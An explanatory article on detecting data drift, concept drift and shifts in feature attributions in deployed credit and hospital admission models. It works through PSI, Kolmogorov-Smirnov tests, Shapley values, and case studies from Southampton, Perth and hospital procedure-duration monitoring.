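# Data drift, concept drift and changes in model explanations as triggers for reviewing and recalibrating deployed models

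## Drift, explanations and review triggers: the basic concepts

A deployed model is a statistical or machine-learning model in everyday use, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of infection or a borrower's risk of default. Its developers fit it to past data and then usually freeze it, so the same inputs produce the same output until somebody installs a new version. Meanwhile, the conditions that produce the inputs and outcomes keep changing, and these changes are called drift. Organisations monitor for drift so that they can review, adjust or withdraw a model before its errors do much harm.

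Many deployed models also provide explanations, usually a list of the inputs that contributed most to a given output. A lender uses the list to tell applicants why they were refused, and a fraud investigator uses it to decide where to look first. Explanations can change while a model is in use too, and some researchers and vendors now propose treating such a change as a warning in itself. How good a warning it is depends on what can cause explanations to change.

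### How the world can change under a model

For example, a bank that lends to individuals might record a set of inputs, X, for each applicant: income, monthly debt payments, the share of card limits in use, and the length of the credit history. The outcome, Y, is whether the borrower defaults within twelve months. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs across applicants, and P(Y) is the overall default rate. The model estimates P(Y|X), the default rate among applicants with a given set of inputs.

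Data drift is a change in P(X). For example, the bank launches a mobile app, and younger people with short credit histories start to apply. The mix of applicants changes, but somebody with a given income, debt and credit history is as likely to default as before. The model may still do worse, because its training data included few people with short histories, so its estimates for them were unreliable from the start.

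Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. Suppose that defaults double from 5 to 10 per cent, but the files of defaulters and of people who repay look the same as before. Bayes' rule then multiplies every applicant's odds of default by the same factor, (10/90)/(5/95), or about 2.1. An applicant whose true risk was 10 per cent now has a risk of 19 per cent. P(Y|X) has therefore changed too, and P(X) has changed a little because more of the files now come from defaulters. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) makes the general point that a change in any one of these distributions forces a change in at least one other, but label shift is distinctive because a single factor accounts for all the changes.

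Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose interest rates rise, and borrowers with large variable-rate debts begin to miss payments they used to make. The applicants look the same on file as before, but those who spend 40 per cent of their income on debt now default at a rate of 11 per cent instead of 6. The default rate among applicants without debts has not changed, so multiplying every predicted risk by the same factor would not correct the model.

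Writers in the field do not agree on these names. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution that generates the data, and call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift". The paper that introduces *Frouros* (2022), a Python library for detecting drift, reports little consensus on the terms and uses the narrower meanings given above. The narrow meanings are more useful to somebody who has to act on an alarm, because a change in who applies and a change in how applicants behave need different repairs and show up in different data.

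A real case can also fit more than one definition. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks every potential customer's file for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to each file. The customers now look riskier, though their risk hasn't changed. On the bank's charts this looks like data drift, but strictly it is also concept drift, because a given number of enquiries now indicates less risk than it did before.

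Drift also varies in its timing. Hinder and colleagues distinguish abrupt changes from incremental ones, in which the distribution moves smoothly, and gradual ones, in which old and new cases mix for a while. They also describe recurring drift, such as seasonal change. A bank that compares each December with the preceding June will find drift every year, so whether analysts find drift depends partly on their reference window (the earlier data against which they compare the live data).

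### Measuring a change in the inputs

Analysts monitor inputs mainly because outcomes come late. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default rate of 5 per cent and must wait twelve months to see whether about five of them default. The wait differs a lot between fields. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, note that outcomes are available almost at once in internet advertising, whereas in medical imaging an expert has to label each case.

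The standard measure in banking is the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst cuts an input, or the model's score, into bins and records the share of cases in each bin during the reference window (e, for expected) and now (a, for actual). Then

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where the sum runs over the bins and ln is the natural logarithm. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no bin can cancel another.

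Suppose the shares of the bank's applicants with low, medium and high card use were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and later become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The low bin contributes −0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, the medium bin nothing, and the high bin 0.1 × ln(1.5), or 0.041, which gives a PSI of about 0.06. If the shares move on to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the two terms are 0.102 and 0.139 and the PSI is about 0.24. Here the shift from the original shares doubles but the PSI nearly quadruples, which makes the index hard to interpret intuitively. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure to use alongside it, the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller share in each bin. The overlap is 90 per cent after the smaller shift and 80 per cent after the larger.

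The usual PSI bands come from a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, according to Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. Below 0.10 the bank doesn't need to act, between 0.10 and 0.25 it should investigate, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. By those bands, the 0.06 requires no action and the 0.24 should be investigated. But the software company Minitab puts severe drift at 0.2 in *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, so the 0.24 would count as severe. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people apply the bands without considering their error rates, meaning how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

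If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of cases n roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins. Sampling noise alone therefore produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n. With ten bins and 50 applicants, that is 0.18, well into the band for investigation. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million such samples and found that 23.6 per cent gave a false alarm by exceeding 0.25. With 500 applicants, practically none exceeded it.

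They also simulated a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.1. With ten bins, the index passed 0.25 in 55 per cent of samples of 50 and in 0.03 per cent of samples of 500. They count the second result as a failure to detect the shift, which seems a little harsh, since a true value of 0.1 is no reason to rebuild a model under Lewis's own bands, and a large sample merely estimates that value well. The first result is more damaging, because it means small portfolios can trigger the alarm without good reason. They propose that the bank state the largest change in any bin's share that it can tolerate, such as five percentage points, and raise the alarm only when the data show a larger change. Setting this threshold still takes judgement, but a credit officer can debate a change of five percentage points more meaningfully than an index value of 0.25.

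The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the usual alternative to the PSI. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and computes how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. In the card-use example, the cumulative shares change from 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 to 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, so the largest gap is 0.1. The test has the opposite weakness to the PSI, because in large samples it can reject stability over very small changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare 100,000 applicants, half of them men, with a later 100,000, of whom 50.5 per cent are men. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15 per cent, although no lender would care about a change of that size.

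If a statistically significant test result is enough to count as drift, large datasets will therefore nearly always drift. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) compared later windows of a public card-fraud dataset, each containing 59,054 transactions, with an earlier training period. Depending on the window, between 54 and 70 per cent of the 376 inputs failed the test. Two separate tests found no change in the relation between inputs and fraud. Klaise and colleagues point out that testing one input at a time can also miss a change, because it does not capture correlations. For example, incomes and debts may each keep the same distribution while large debts shift to people with small incomes.

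### Measuring the model's performance

Once outcomes are known, the two most important measures are AUROC and calibration. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter above a random repayer. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of 100 applicants with a predicted risk of 5 per cent, about five default. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every estimate from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the probabilities too low to use for setting a price or a reserve.

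Label shift breaks calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among defaulters and among repayers, and label shift changes neither distribution. Suppose the model's average estimate was 15 per cent among eventual defaulters and 4.5 per cent among the rest, or about 5 per cent overall. When the default rate doubles to 10 per cent, the larger share of defaulter-type files raises the overall average estimate only to about 5.6 per cent. A bank that looked at average scores would see a slight rise and could easily mistake it for noise.

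Averages can also hide data drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that two inputs can shift at once, one towards lower risk and one towards higher, and leave the average prediction unchanged. An analyst who watches only that average would conclude that the population is stable.

### What an attribution is

A feature attribution measures how much one input contributed to one prediction. Most monitoring work uses Shapley values, a 1953 method from game theory for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its partners. In machine learning, the inputs are the partners and the prediction is the gain. The calculation reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order of the inputs.

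Two inputs are enough to show it. The average predicted risk across the bank's reference applicants is 5 per cent. If only an applicant's high card use is known, the expected prediction is 9 per cent; if only her low income is known, 7 per cent; with both, 12 per cent. Card use adds 4 points when it comes first and 5 when it comes second (from 7 to 12), so its Shapley value is 4.5. Income adds 2 points or 3, so its value is 2.5. The two sum to 7 points, which is exactly the distance from 5 to 12. This property is additivity, and it holds for any number of inputs p:

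prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ

where each φ is one input's Shapley value. In practice analysts compute the values with software such as SHAP, which often has to approximate them.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) gives the full formula for the Shapley value, which uses the model, the applicant's inputs and an average over reference data, but no outcomes. A Shapley value therefore explains the model's output regardless of whether the borrower later defaults.

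An attribution shift is a measured change in the distribution or ranking of such values. It can arise in two ways. One is that a frozen model is applied to new data. If the bank keeps the reference data behind the average fixed, the applicant in the example gets the same 4.5 and 2.5 in March as in January, but the mix of other applicants changes. With more young applicants, the length of the credit history has a large value for more people, so the distribution of its values shifts. Mougan and colleagues prove that such a shift can occur even while the distribution of predictions stays the same.

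Or the bank may retrain the model, which changes the function itself, and explain the same applicants again. Income and average account balance carry much the same information, so one version may give more weight to income and the next to the balance, while approving almost the same applicants. Tahvildari, in a conference abstract on credit-risk models, sums up the pattern as "Explanations Changed, Predictions Did Not." A customer who applies twice with an identical file could then be refused both times but given a different reason each time.

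If a bank compares last quarter's attributions from the old model version with this quarter's from the new one, it cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the change in applicants and how much from the change in version. It can separate the two with little extra work by running one version on both quarters' applicants, then running both versions on one stored set of applicants.

### When explanations get worse

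An attribution shift may be entirely appropriate. If short histories have become common among applicants, they should appear more often in explanations. But organisations worry about explanations getting worse, and this problem has no settled name. One term, "explainability regression", borrows from software engineering, where a regression is something that worked in the old version but not in the new one. Pathak (2026) uses the term "explainability debt" in *TRACE*, and Ozechi describes a decline in explanation fidelity. A usable definition of the problem is a loss of faithfulness, stability, or usability for the person who must act on the explanation, and each of these needs its own check.

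An explanation is faithful if the inputs it names drive the model's output, which can be tested directly by altering those inputs. Ozechi tested an Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector that scores a transaction by how few random splits separate it from the rest, with ExIFFI, an explanation method that attributes the score to the inputs used in those splits. He replaced each transaction's five top-ranked inputs with their medians from the training period, rescored the transaction and recorded the relative change in score. The explanations passed easily at the start, when replacing the single top-ranked input moved the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one. Over four later windows, the frozen detector's average score change fell from 0.0349 to 0.0317, a drop of 9.1 per cent. The input rankings changed little over the same period, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between successive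 windows, so a monitor that compared rankings would probably have missed the drop.

It is a modest result, from a single-author preprint on one dataset. Part of the fall may only mean that importance had spread more thinly, since the top five inputs held 18 per cent of it in the first window and 17 per cent in the last. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alerts that are right, also dropped from 0.27 to 0.20. Any ordinary performance monitor with access to the fraud labels would have caught that drop first.

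Stability means that an explanation method gives nearly the same reasons when it explains the same case twice or explains two nearly identical cases. Some methods are unstable even before any drift occurs. For example, LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to random samples around it, can give different explanations of the same prediction on different runs. A stable explanation can still be wrong, and Ozechi's rankings show how stability and faithfulness can differ.

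Researchers skip the usability check most often, because it needs people. In Ozechi's figures, the importance in the average explanation was spread as widely as it would be over 206 equally weighted inputs, rising to 222 by the end. An analyst who reads the top five reasons sees less than a fifth of the explanation's total importance, however faithful those five are. To test usability, an organisation would have to give explanations to loan officers and see whether they can state the reason for a refusal, spot a wrong entry in the file, or name something the applicant could change, since neither faithfulness nor stability guarantees that they can.

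Pathak combines several such qualities into one score, with a weight of 50 per cent for how much of the prediction the top inputs account for, 30 per cent for agreement between SHAP and LIME, and 20 per cent for consistency over time. Explainability debt is the share of decisions that score below a set threshold. In the case study, a fraud system kept an accuracy of 98.46 per cent while 23 per cent of its decisions fell below the threshold, including 62 per cent of those in the riskiest category. If true, this pattern would most deserve an alarm, because the explanations fail while accuracy looks fine. But the paper doesn't name the system, nobody else has checked the account, and the numbers are inconsistent. The debt supposedly grew by 0.008 a week and was on course to reach 0.25 in week 50. A straight line through those figures gives a debt of −0.15 in week 0, and a share of decisions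 cannot be negative. The paper is better evidence that people want such a measure than that this one works.

Attribution shift and explainability regression can each occur without the other. The bank's new young applicants cause a shift but no regression. A regression can occur without a noticeable shift if the bank retrains its model but keeps the old letter template, which turns top-ranked inputs into sentences and still prints "account balance" as "insufficient income". The attributions might hardly differ from last month's, but the refused applicant would get a false reason.

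### Which signals move under which change

The definitions above largely determine which changes a monitor can detect. In the first three rows of the table below, the model is frozen. In the last row, the bank retrains it and scores the same applicants again. "Stays" means that a quantity does not change beyond sampling noise.

| What changes | Input measures (PSI, Kolmogorov-Smirnov) | Predictions | Attributions | Calibration | AUROC |
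|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only, P(X) | Move | Usually move | Usually move | May move | May move |
| Outcome rate, with the inputs typical of each outcome fixed | Move, often slightly | Move, but too little | Move, often slightly | Breaks | Stays |
| Input-outcome relation only, P(Y\|X) | Stay | Stay | Stay | Usually breaks | Usually moves |
| The model, through retraining | Stay | May move | May move, even where predictions stay | May move | May move |

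Monitoring attributions, unlike monitoring raw inputs, filters out drift that cannot affect the model's output. This is the best argument for it, and it follows from the row for inputs. An input that the model ignores has a Shapley value of zero for everyone, before and after any drift. If applicants switch to a new brand of phone and the model does not use phone brand, the PSI for that input jumps but its attribution stays at zero.

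The row for the input-outcome relation gives the best argument against relying on attributions. A frozen model f predicts f(x) for an applicant with inputs x, and the attributions depend on f, x and the fixed reference data. Y appears in none of these. If only P(Y|X) changes, the mix of applicants stays the same, and so do the distributions of predictions and attributions. In the lending example, the model still predicts a 6 per cent default risk for applicants who spend 40 per cent of their income on debt, with the same attributions as before, although 11 per cent of them now default. An alarm built on inputs, predictions and attributions will go off no more often than its false-alarm rate, however high the default rate rises.

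Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method cannot detect a change in only the relation between inputs and outcomes, because such a change leaves the model's behaviour the same and shows up only in data that include outcomes. Ozechi writes that when this relation changes, the features behind a model's outputs should change too. That is true only after someone has retrained the model on the new outcomes.

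Pure concept drift is probably rare. A rise in interest rates that changes the relation between inputs and defaults also changes who applies for loans, so input measures and attributions may well move in the same month. The resulting alarm is useful, but it responds to the change in applicants, and its size does not indicate how much defaults have changed.

### From a measurement to an obligation

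A monitored quantity becomes a governance signal only when an organisation gives it a threshold, a named owner and a prescribed response. Lewis's 1994 bands had a threshold and a response but no owner. A fuller rule for the bank might be that if the PSI for card use passes 0.25 on at least 1,000 applications in a month, the head of credit modelling must report the cause to the risk committee within ten working days. The minimum of 1,000 limits the sampling noise described above.

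Klaise and colleagues observe that setting thresholds takes knowledge of the field, and that it is difficult to do so in a way that limits false alarms. A bank that tests 40 stable inputs every month at the 5 per cent level will get two false alarms a month on average, and an owner who receives that many soon stops reading them. Thresholds should also reflect the stakes. Du Pisanie and colleagues review a measure whose threshold the bank sets lower for a scorecard that could lose it more money.

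There are five usual responses, and investigation nearly always comes first. A stability index cannot distinguish a new kind of customer from an error in recording an input, and it does not measure the effect on predictions. The investigator must find out which row of the table applies, which often requires outcome data.

Recalibration adjusts the model's output probabilities without changing how it uses its inputs. It suits label shift, where multiplying all the odds by the same factor corrects every estimate without changing the ranking of applicants. It cannot correct the estimates in the interest-rate example, where only indebted borrowers became riskier.

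Retraining fits the model again on newer data and can deal with concept drift, but the bank needs outcomes from after the change. For a twelve-month default, that means waiting at least a year for a complete set. Retraining can also change every explanation the model produces, so the bank needs to test the explanations again. In Ozechi's experiment, the old detector's explanations moved an updated detector's score only 72 to 77 per cent as much as the updated detector's own explanations did. The old explanations were still about 14 to 16 times better than random choices, but a bank that must tell a customer the current reason for a decision should not rely on explanations from last year's model.

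Rolling back means restoring the previous version of the model. It helps when an update caused the problem, such as when the reasons given for decisions change overnight after retraining, but not when the borrowers have changed. Withdrawal means taking the model out of use and having people or a simpler rule make the decisions until a replacement is ready.

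## Two hospital models monitored through their explanations

An emergency department can plan beds better if it knows early which patients will be admitted. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) built a model for Southampton General Hospital in England that predicts this at triage, when a nurse first sorts patients by urgency. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, they applied it to patients from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic and concluded that feature attributions could show when such a model needs retraining, perhaps before its accuracy falls. In an earlier experiment, with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, researchers measured how much each input contributed to the model's errors instead of to its predictions. This is much better at finding faults, but it requires knowing the actual outcomes.

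### The Southampton model before and during the pandemic

The team collected 82,402 adult attendances from 1 April 2019 to 30 April 2020 and split them by date. They trained the model on the first 40,309, used the next 37,367 as a pre-pandemic test, and kept the last 4,726, from the national lockdown of 23 March onwards, as a pandemic test. The inputs included age, mode of arrival, the main complaint, vital signs, and conditions noted at earlier visits, although 45 per cent of attendances had no such history. The model used gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors left by the ones before it. The researchers ran the frozen model over stored records to simulate live use, so no clinician relied on it.

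The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.852 to 0.859 and 0.814 to 0.837) do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the model still ranked patients fairly well. In the first weeks of March 2020, the weekly AUROC did not fall significantly, even though fewer people were already walking in, the average patient was older, and staff were recording vital signs more often.

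Small weekly samples may partly explain this delay. The pandemic group averaged about 850 attendances a week. Its confidence interval is roughly ±0.012 with all 4,726 attendances and would widen to about ±0.027 with 850. The weeks before lockdown were busier, so their intervals were probably nearer ±0.02, but the model's performance fell by only 0.03 in total. Two-thirds of that fall could have happened in early March without producing a significant change on the weekly chart.

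Another measure, average precision, rose during the pandemic. Precision is the share of predicted admissions that are correct, and average precision summarises it over all possible cut-offs. Both depend heavily on the share of patients the hospital admits. Suppose the hospital admits 300 out of 1,000 patients, and the model identifies 225 of them but also flags 140 of the 700 who go home. Its precision is 225/365, or 62 per cent. Later the hospital admits 400 out of 1,000. The model again identifies three-quarters of them, 300, but also flags 150 of the 600 who go home. Its precision rises to 300/450, or 67 per cent, even though its false-alarm rate has risen from 20 to 25 per cent.

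Those numbers are invented, but Duckworth and colleagues found the same pattern. The admission rate rose sharply, and when they set the model to catch 75 per cent of real admissions, it wrongly predicted admission for a larger proportion of the patients who went home. Precision still rose, so a hospital that monitored only precision would have thought the model had improved.

The fall in AUROC is also hard to interpret, because it has two possible causes. Many people with minor wounds and limb injuries, whom a model can easily rank as low-risk, stopped coming. Without them, the average pair of patients is harder to rank correctly, so AUROC can fall even if the model's estimate for each remaining patient is as good as before. Retraining would not change this mix of patients. The other possible cause is concept drift, in which doctors began to admit or discharge similar patients differently.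 Duckworth and colleagues say that performance measures alone are not enough to tell which of the two occurred.

### What the attributions revealed

The team calculated Shapley values for every attendance and plotted weekly averages. Because Shapley values are additive, they tend to grow for all inputs when more patients are seriously ill and predictions rise. A chart of raw averages might then show many inputs becoming more important at once. To prevent this, the team took the absolute values before averaging and divided each by the patient's total, so that every patient's values sum to one.

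For example, if arrival mode, age and complaint have attributions of 10, 6 and 4 percentage points, their shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A sicker patient with attributions of 20, 12 and 8 has the same shares. But shares also have a drawback, because one can rise only if another falls. If staff start to enter a vague complaint code and the complaint's attribution drops from 4 points to zero, arrival mode's share rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, although it still contributes the same 10 points.

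Three inputs gained noticeably in importance: respiration rate, arrival mode and the "triage discriminator", a finer code that the nurse adds to the main complaint. The complaint at registration, the complaint at triage and the number of existing conditions lost importance. Because the complaint fields lost importance, some of the gains could be the arithmetic effect just described. That effect is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because the same three inputs also gained when the researchers compared average absolute values before and during the pandemic.

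The causes were mostly practical. The hospital used vital signs to assess COVID-19 risk, so more records contained them. The drop in walk-in patients made arrival mode more informative. The record system had no COVID-19 category at first, so staff chose general complaints such as "unwell adult" and recorded the respiratory symptoms in the discriminator. After the hospital added a COVID-19 category, a model trained before the pandemic would have treated it as missing information.

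This is the most useful part of the study. An investigator couldn't locate the problem from a lower AUROC alone, but the fall in the complaint fields' importance would have led them to the codes that staff were choosing. The remedy might then be to add a new category to the model or to change how staff fill in the form.

### Would they have given an early warning?

Duckworth and colleagues propose that tracking the normalised values could trigger retraining before performance drops significantly. Respiration rate did gain importance in March, when the weekly AUROC had not yet fallen significantly. But they chose the inputs for the chart after the fact, taking the three that gained the most importance and the three that lost the most. Someone monitoring the model in March 2020 would have had a curve for every input and no way of knowing which mattered, and with enough curves, one is nearly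 always unusually high. Duckworth and colleagues set no threshold, so they cannot give a false-alarm rate.

The respiration-rate curve had also peaked in December 2019, possibly because of flu, while AUROC remained stable. A threshold below that peak would have prompted the hospital to retrain a model that was working normally, but one above it would have triggered later in March. The hospital also had no normal winter for comparison. At the average rate of attendance, the training records would have ended in early October, so they probably didn't include a flu season.

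Duckworth and colleagues count the December peak as a success because they also suggest using attributions to spot emerging illness in the local population. The peak is useful to a bed manager, who wants to know that flu has arrived, but it is a false alarm for the person responsible for the model. The hospital would have to decide whether the signal is meant to detect illness or to monitor the model before it could judge whether the signal works.

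The study also doesn't compare attributions with simpler measures. The share of patients who walked in and the share with recorded vital signs both changed sharply, and simple counts would have shown both changes. The authors argue that attributions are better than input statistics because they measure how much a change matters to the model. That helps with diagnosis, but they did not test whether attributions would have detected the changes sooner. They also did not retrain the model, so it is unknown whether retraining was the right response.

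Early warning from attributions is also less useful in an emergency department, because the department usually learns within a day whether a patient was admitted. The number of patients each week, rather than a wait for outcomes, limits its performance monitoring. The case for using attributions as a substitute measure is stronger in lending.

The authors also claim that a drop in performance without a significant change in normalised attributions points directly to concept drift. That pattern is consistent with a change in P(Y|X) alone, but it could not be used to diagnose concept drift in Southampton, where performance and attributions both changed. The authors concede that they cannot formally detect concept drift.

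An experiment in which the researchers know when the drift began would give better evidence of lead time. *A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* presents such an experiment, on a public dataset of network intrusions, as the first quantitative demonstration that explanations drift before performance does. Feature importance reportedly shifts in the third time window and accuracy falls in the fifth. However, the researchers introduced the drift in the fifth window, so it cannot have caused the change in the third. They also trained a new model for each window, and ordinary differences between models could explain the early shift. Accuracy fell in the same window in which the drift began, so there was no delay during which explanations could have given an early warning.

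### Six years of a similar model in Australia

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, followed a comparable model for much longer, without creating any artificial drift. They took 589,310 real presentations to a hospital near Perth, Western Australia, trained a model on the 133,814 from 2016 and 2017, and replayed the 455,496 from 2018 to 2023 in order, one quarter at a time. They kept one version of the model frozen, retrained a second every six months, and retrained a third every quarter, each time on all the data so far.

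| Measure | Frozen model, 2016–17 | Frozen model, 2018–23 | Retrained half-yearly, 2018–23 | Retrained quarterly, 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Average daily bed error | 0.035 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

These figures come from the paper's results; its abstract swaps the last two bed errors. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. To calculate the bed error, the researchers added up each day's predicted probabilities to get the expected number of admissions, subtracted the actual number, and averaged the differences over the quarter. A value as low as 0.035 seems possible only if days with too many predicted admissions cancel out days with too few. The measure therefore shows whether a model consistently predicts too many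 or too few admissions, but not how large a typical day's error is.

The hospital admitted about 62 patients a day in the later period, so an error of 7.4 beds is about 12 per cent. The frozen model still ranked patients well, with a higher average AUROC than in its training years, but its probabilities drifted away from the real frequencies, and bed planners need the probabilities. The Southampton study reported AUROC, precision and error counts but not calibration, so its model might have had a similar problem.

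Input monitoring would not have helped much in deciding when to review the model. The population stability index for the presenting complaint exceeded 0.25, the usual level for serious drift, in all but one of the 24 quarters, even in 2018, when the frozen and retrained models performed about equally well. The index for the time since a patient's last emergency visit was moderate in 2018 and 2019 and mostly above 0.25 after 2020. Williams and colleagues attribute this rise to patients returning more often. Longer hospital records could also have raised the index, since the researchers entered three years for anyone without a recorded visit.

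They also trained a classifier to tell presentations in 2016 and 2017 from later ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.701, where 0.5 would mean it could not tell the two periods apart. Mougan and colleagues apply the same technique to attributions instead of inputs. In the Australian study, the result confirms that the patients or their records changed, but a single AUROC for six years cannot show when the change began to harm performance. The frozen model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, and its worst quarter was the first of 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave.

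Williams and colleagues use "concept drift" to mean a decline in performance, whatever its cause, so they do not show how much of the bed error came from a changed relation between inputs and admissions and how much from a changed mix of patients. Data drift is a plausible contributor, because both inputs with a high stability index were among the model's six most important.

Retraining reduced the average bed error by 40 to 46 per cent, but even the retrained models' errors grew over the six years. The researchers suspect that older records outweighed recent changes, because each new training set included everything since 2016. Retraining every quarter was no better than retraining every six months, with an estimated difference of 0.12 beds and a confidence interval that easily includes zero. They didn't try recalibration alone, which might have corrected the daily totals with less work.

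They also calculated Shapley values, but only to rank the inputs of the quarterly retrained model over the whole period. With 24 quarters of known errors, the same records could show whether a frozen model's attributions change before its bed error rises, and how often they change without a rise in error. That would be a far better test of the Southampton proposal than a single pandemic.

### Attributing the error instead of the prediction

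The Shapley values in these hospital studies explain predictions. If outcomes are available, an analyst can instead calculate how much each input increases or reduces the model's error. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts the duration of hospital procedures in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the preprint of *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). They deliberately swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data.

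The calculation resembles the ordinary one, except that it tracks the expected error as it reveals each input. For a single procedure,

error = expected error with no inputs known + ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₚ

where each ψ is one input's contribution. A negative value means that the input makes the prediction more accurate, and a positive value means that it makes it less accurate.

Suppose room 6 is used for long heart operations and room 13 for short ones, and the model uses only the type of procedure and whether the room is number 6. For a typical operation in room 6, the expected error is 60 minutes with neither input known, 40 with only the room, 30 with only the procedure, and 15 with both. Adding the room first reduces the error by 20 minutes, and adding it second reduces the error by 15, so its value is the average change, −17.5 minutes.

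After the swap, a short operation from room 13 appears in the records as a room 6 case. The expected error is still 60 minutes with neither input and 30 with only the procedure, but it is 80 with only the room, because the model now predicts a long operation. With both inputs it is 35. The room adds 20 minutes of error when it comes first and 5 when it comes second, so its value is now +12.5, which means it increases the error it used to reduce.

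In the experiment, the overall error curve did not visibly change after the swap, but the curve for room 6 changed clearly when it happened. Averaging over all operations can hide such a change. Suppose each of the two rooms hosts 2 per cent of operations and the swap adds 20 minutes to the error of every affected case. The average error across the hospital then rises by 0.8 minutes. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, an average over 1,000 operations has a sampling error of about 1.3 minutes, so the rise cannot be distinguished from noise.

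The average value for the room 6 input moves by 0.6 minutes, from −0.35 to +0.25. Individual values are close to zero for the 98 per cent of operations not recorded in that room, so the sampling error of the average is less than 0.1 minutes. The change is slightly smaller than the change in overall error but far easier to see, because the random errors of the other operations no longer obscure it.

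Other common monitors would probably also have missed the fault. If the two rooms are equally busy, each code appears as often after the swap as before, so the population stability index for either room stays near zero. Ordinary attributions would change little, because the frozen model still adds about the same amount of time to any case marked as room 6. The swap is concept drift by the definitions used here, since a given room code now corresponds to a different duration. An analyst can detect it only by comparing predictions with outcomes or by noticing that heart operations have moved to an unlikely room.

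A planted error is an easy test, though, because the researchers knew which of the model's many inputs to plot. Two changes they had not planted are more persuasive. The curve for general anaesthesia had a temporary spike, which they traced to a previously unnoticed fault that had left the field blank in some records. The curve for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, rose gradually until an input that had once reduced the model's error was increasing it. The cause was a real change in how long a procedure for treating the condition took.

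The three cases need different responses. An engineer should correct the swapped room codes, because a model retrained on the faulty records would learn the wrong meaning of each room and break again once somebody fixed them. The blank anaesthesia field also needs a repair to the data. Only the atrial fibrillation drift is a good reason to retrain. An engineer cannot tell from the curves alone whether to repair the data or retrain, but a sudden jump, a temporary spike and a slow climb suggest different things to check, and each curve shows which input to check first.

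Lundberg and colleagues did not run the method as an alarm, so, like the Southampton team, they have no false-alarm rate to report. A hospital whose model has hundreds of inputs would have hundreds of curves to watch. The method also needs outcomes. A hospital knows how long an operation took as soon as it ends, but a bank using the method on twelve-month defaults would find a swapped code a year late.

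### Estimating the error before outcomes arrive

*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended to remove that delay, called Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE). XPE first matches each new case to a similar earlier one whose outcome is known. It does this with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another, which here keeps the total distance between matched cases as small as possible. XPE then assumes that the new case will have the same outcome as the earlier one.

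Next, it works out which changed inputs matter. Suppose that a faulty monitor starts to overstate blood pressure by 20 points. XPE takes a new patient and the matched earlier patient, and builds mixtures of the two, with some inputs at their new values and the rest at their old ones. For any set K of inputs at their new values, the estimated error is

v(K) = L(f(new values for K, old values for the rest), ŷ)

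where f is the model, ŷ is the borrowed outcome and L measures the error. Shapley values then divide the total change in error among the inputs. If the error rises mainly when blood pressure takes its new value, most of the blame goes to blood pressure, and the hospital can check the monitor before a single new outcome arrives.

All this depends on the borrowed outcomes being right. Formally, Decker and colleagues require the shift to act like a transformation of the inputs that hardly changes the probability of each outcome. If no probability changes by more than ε and error is measured from 0 to 1, the estimated performance is within 2ε of the real performance. They acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive but point out that nobody can estimate performance without outcomes unless they make some assumption of this kind about the drift.

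A dirty camera lens meets the condition, since a smudge on an X-ray image doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. The swapped rooms would also meet it, provided that the matching finds the right earlier operations, because a wrong code does not make an operation longer. The atrial fibrillation drift would not meet it, because XPE would use the old durations and the model would appear as accurate as before.

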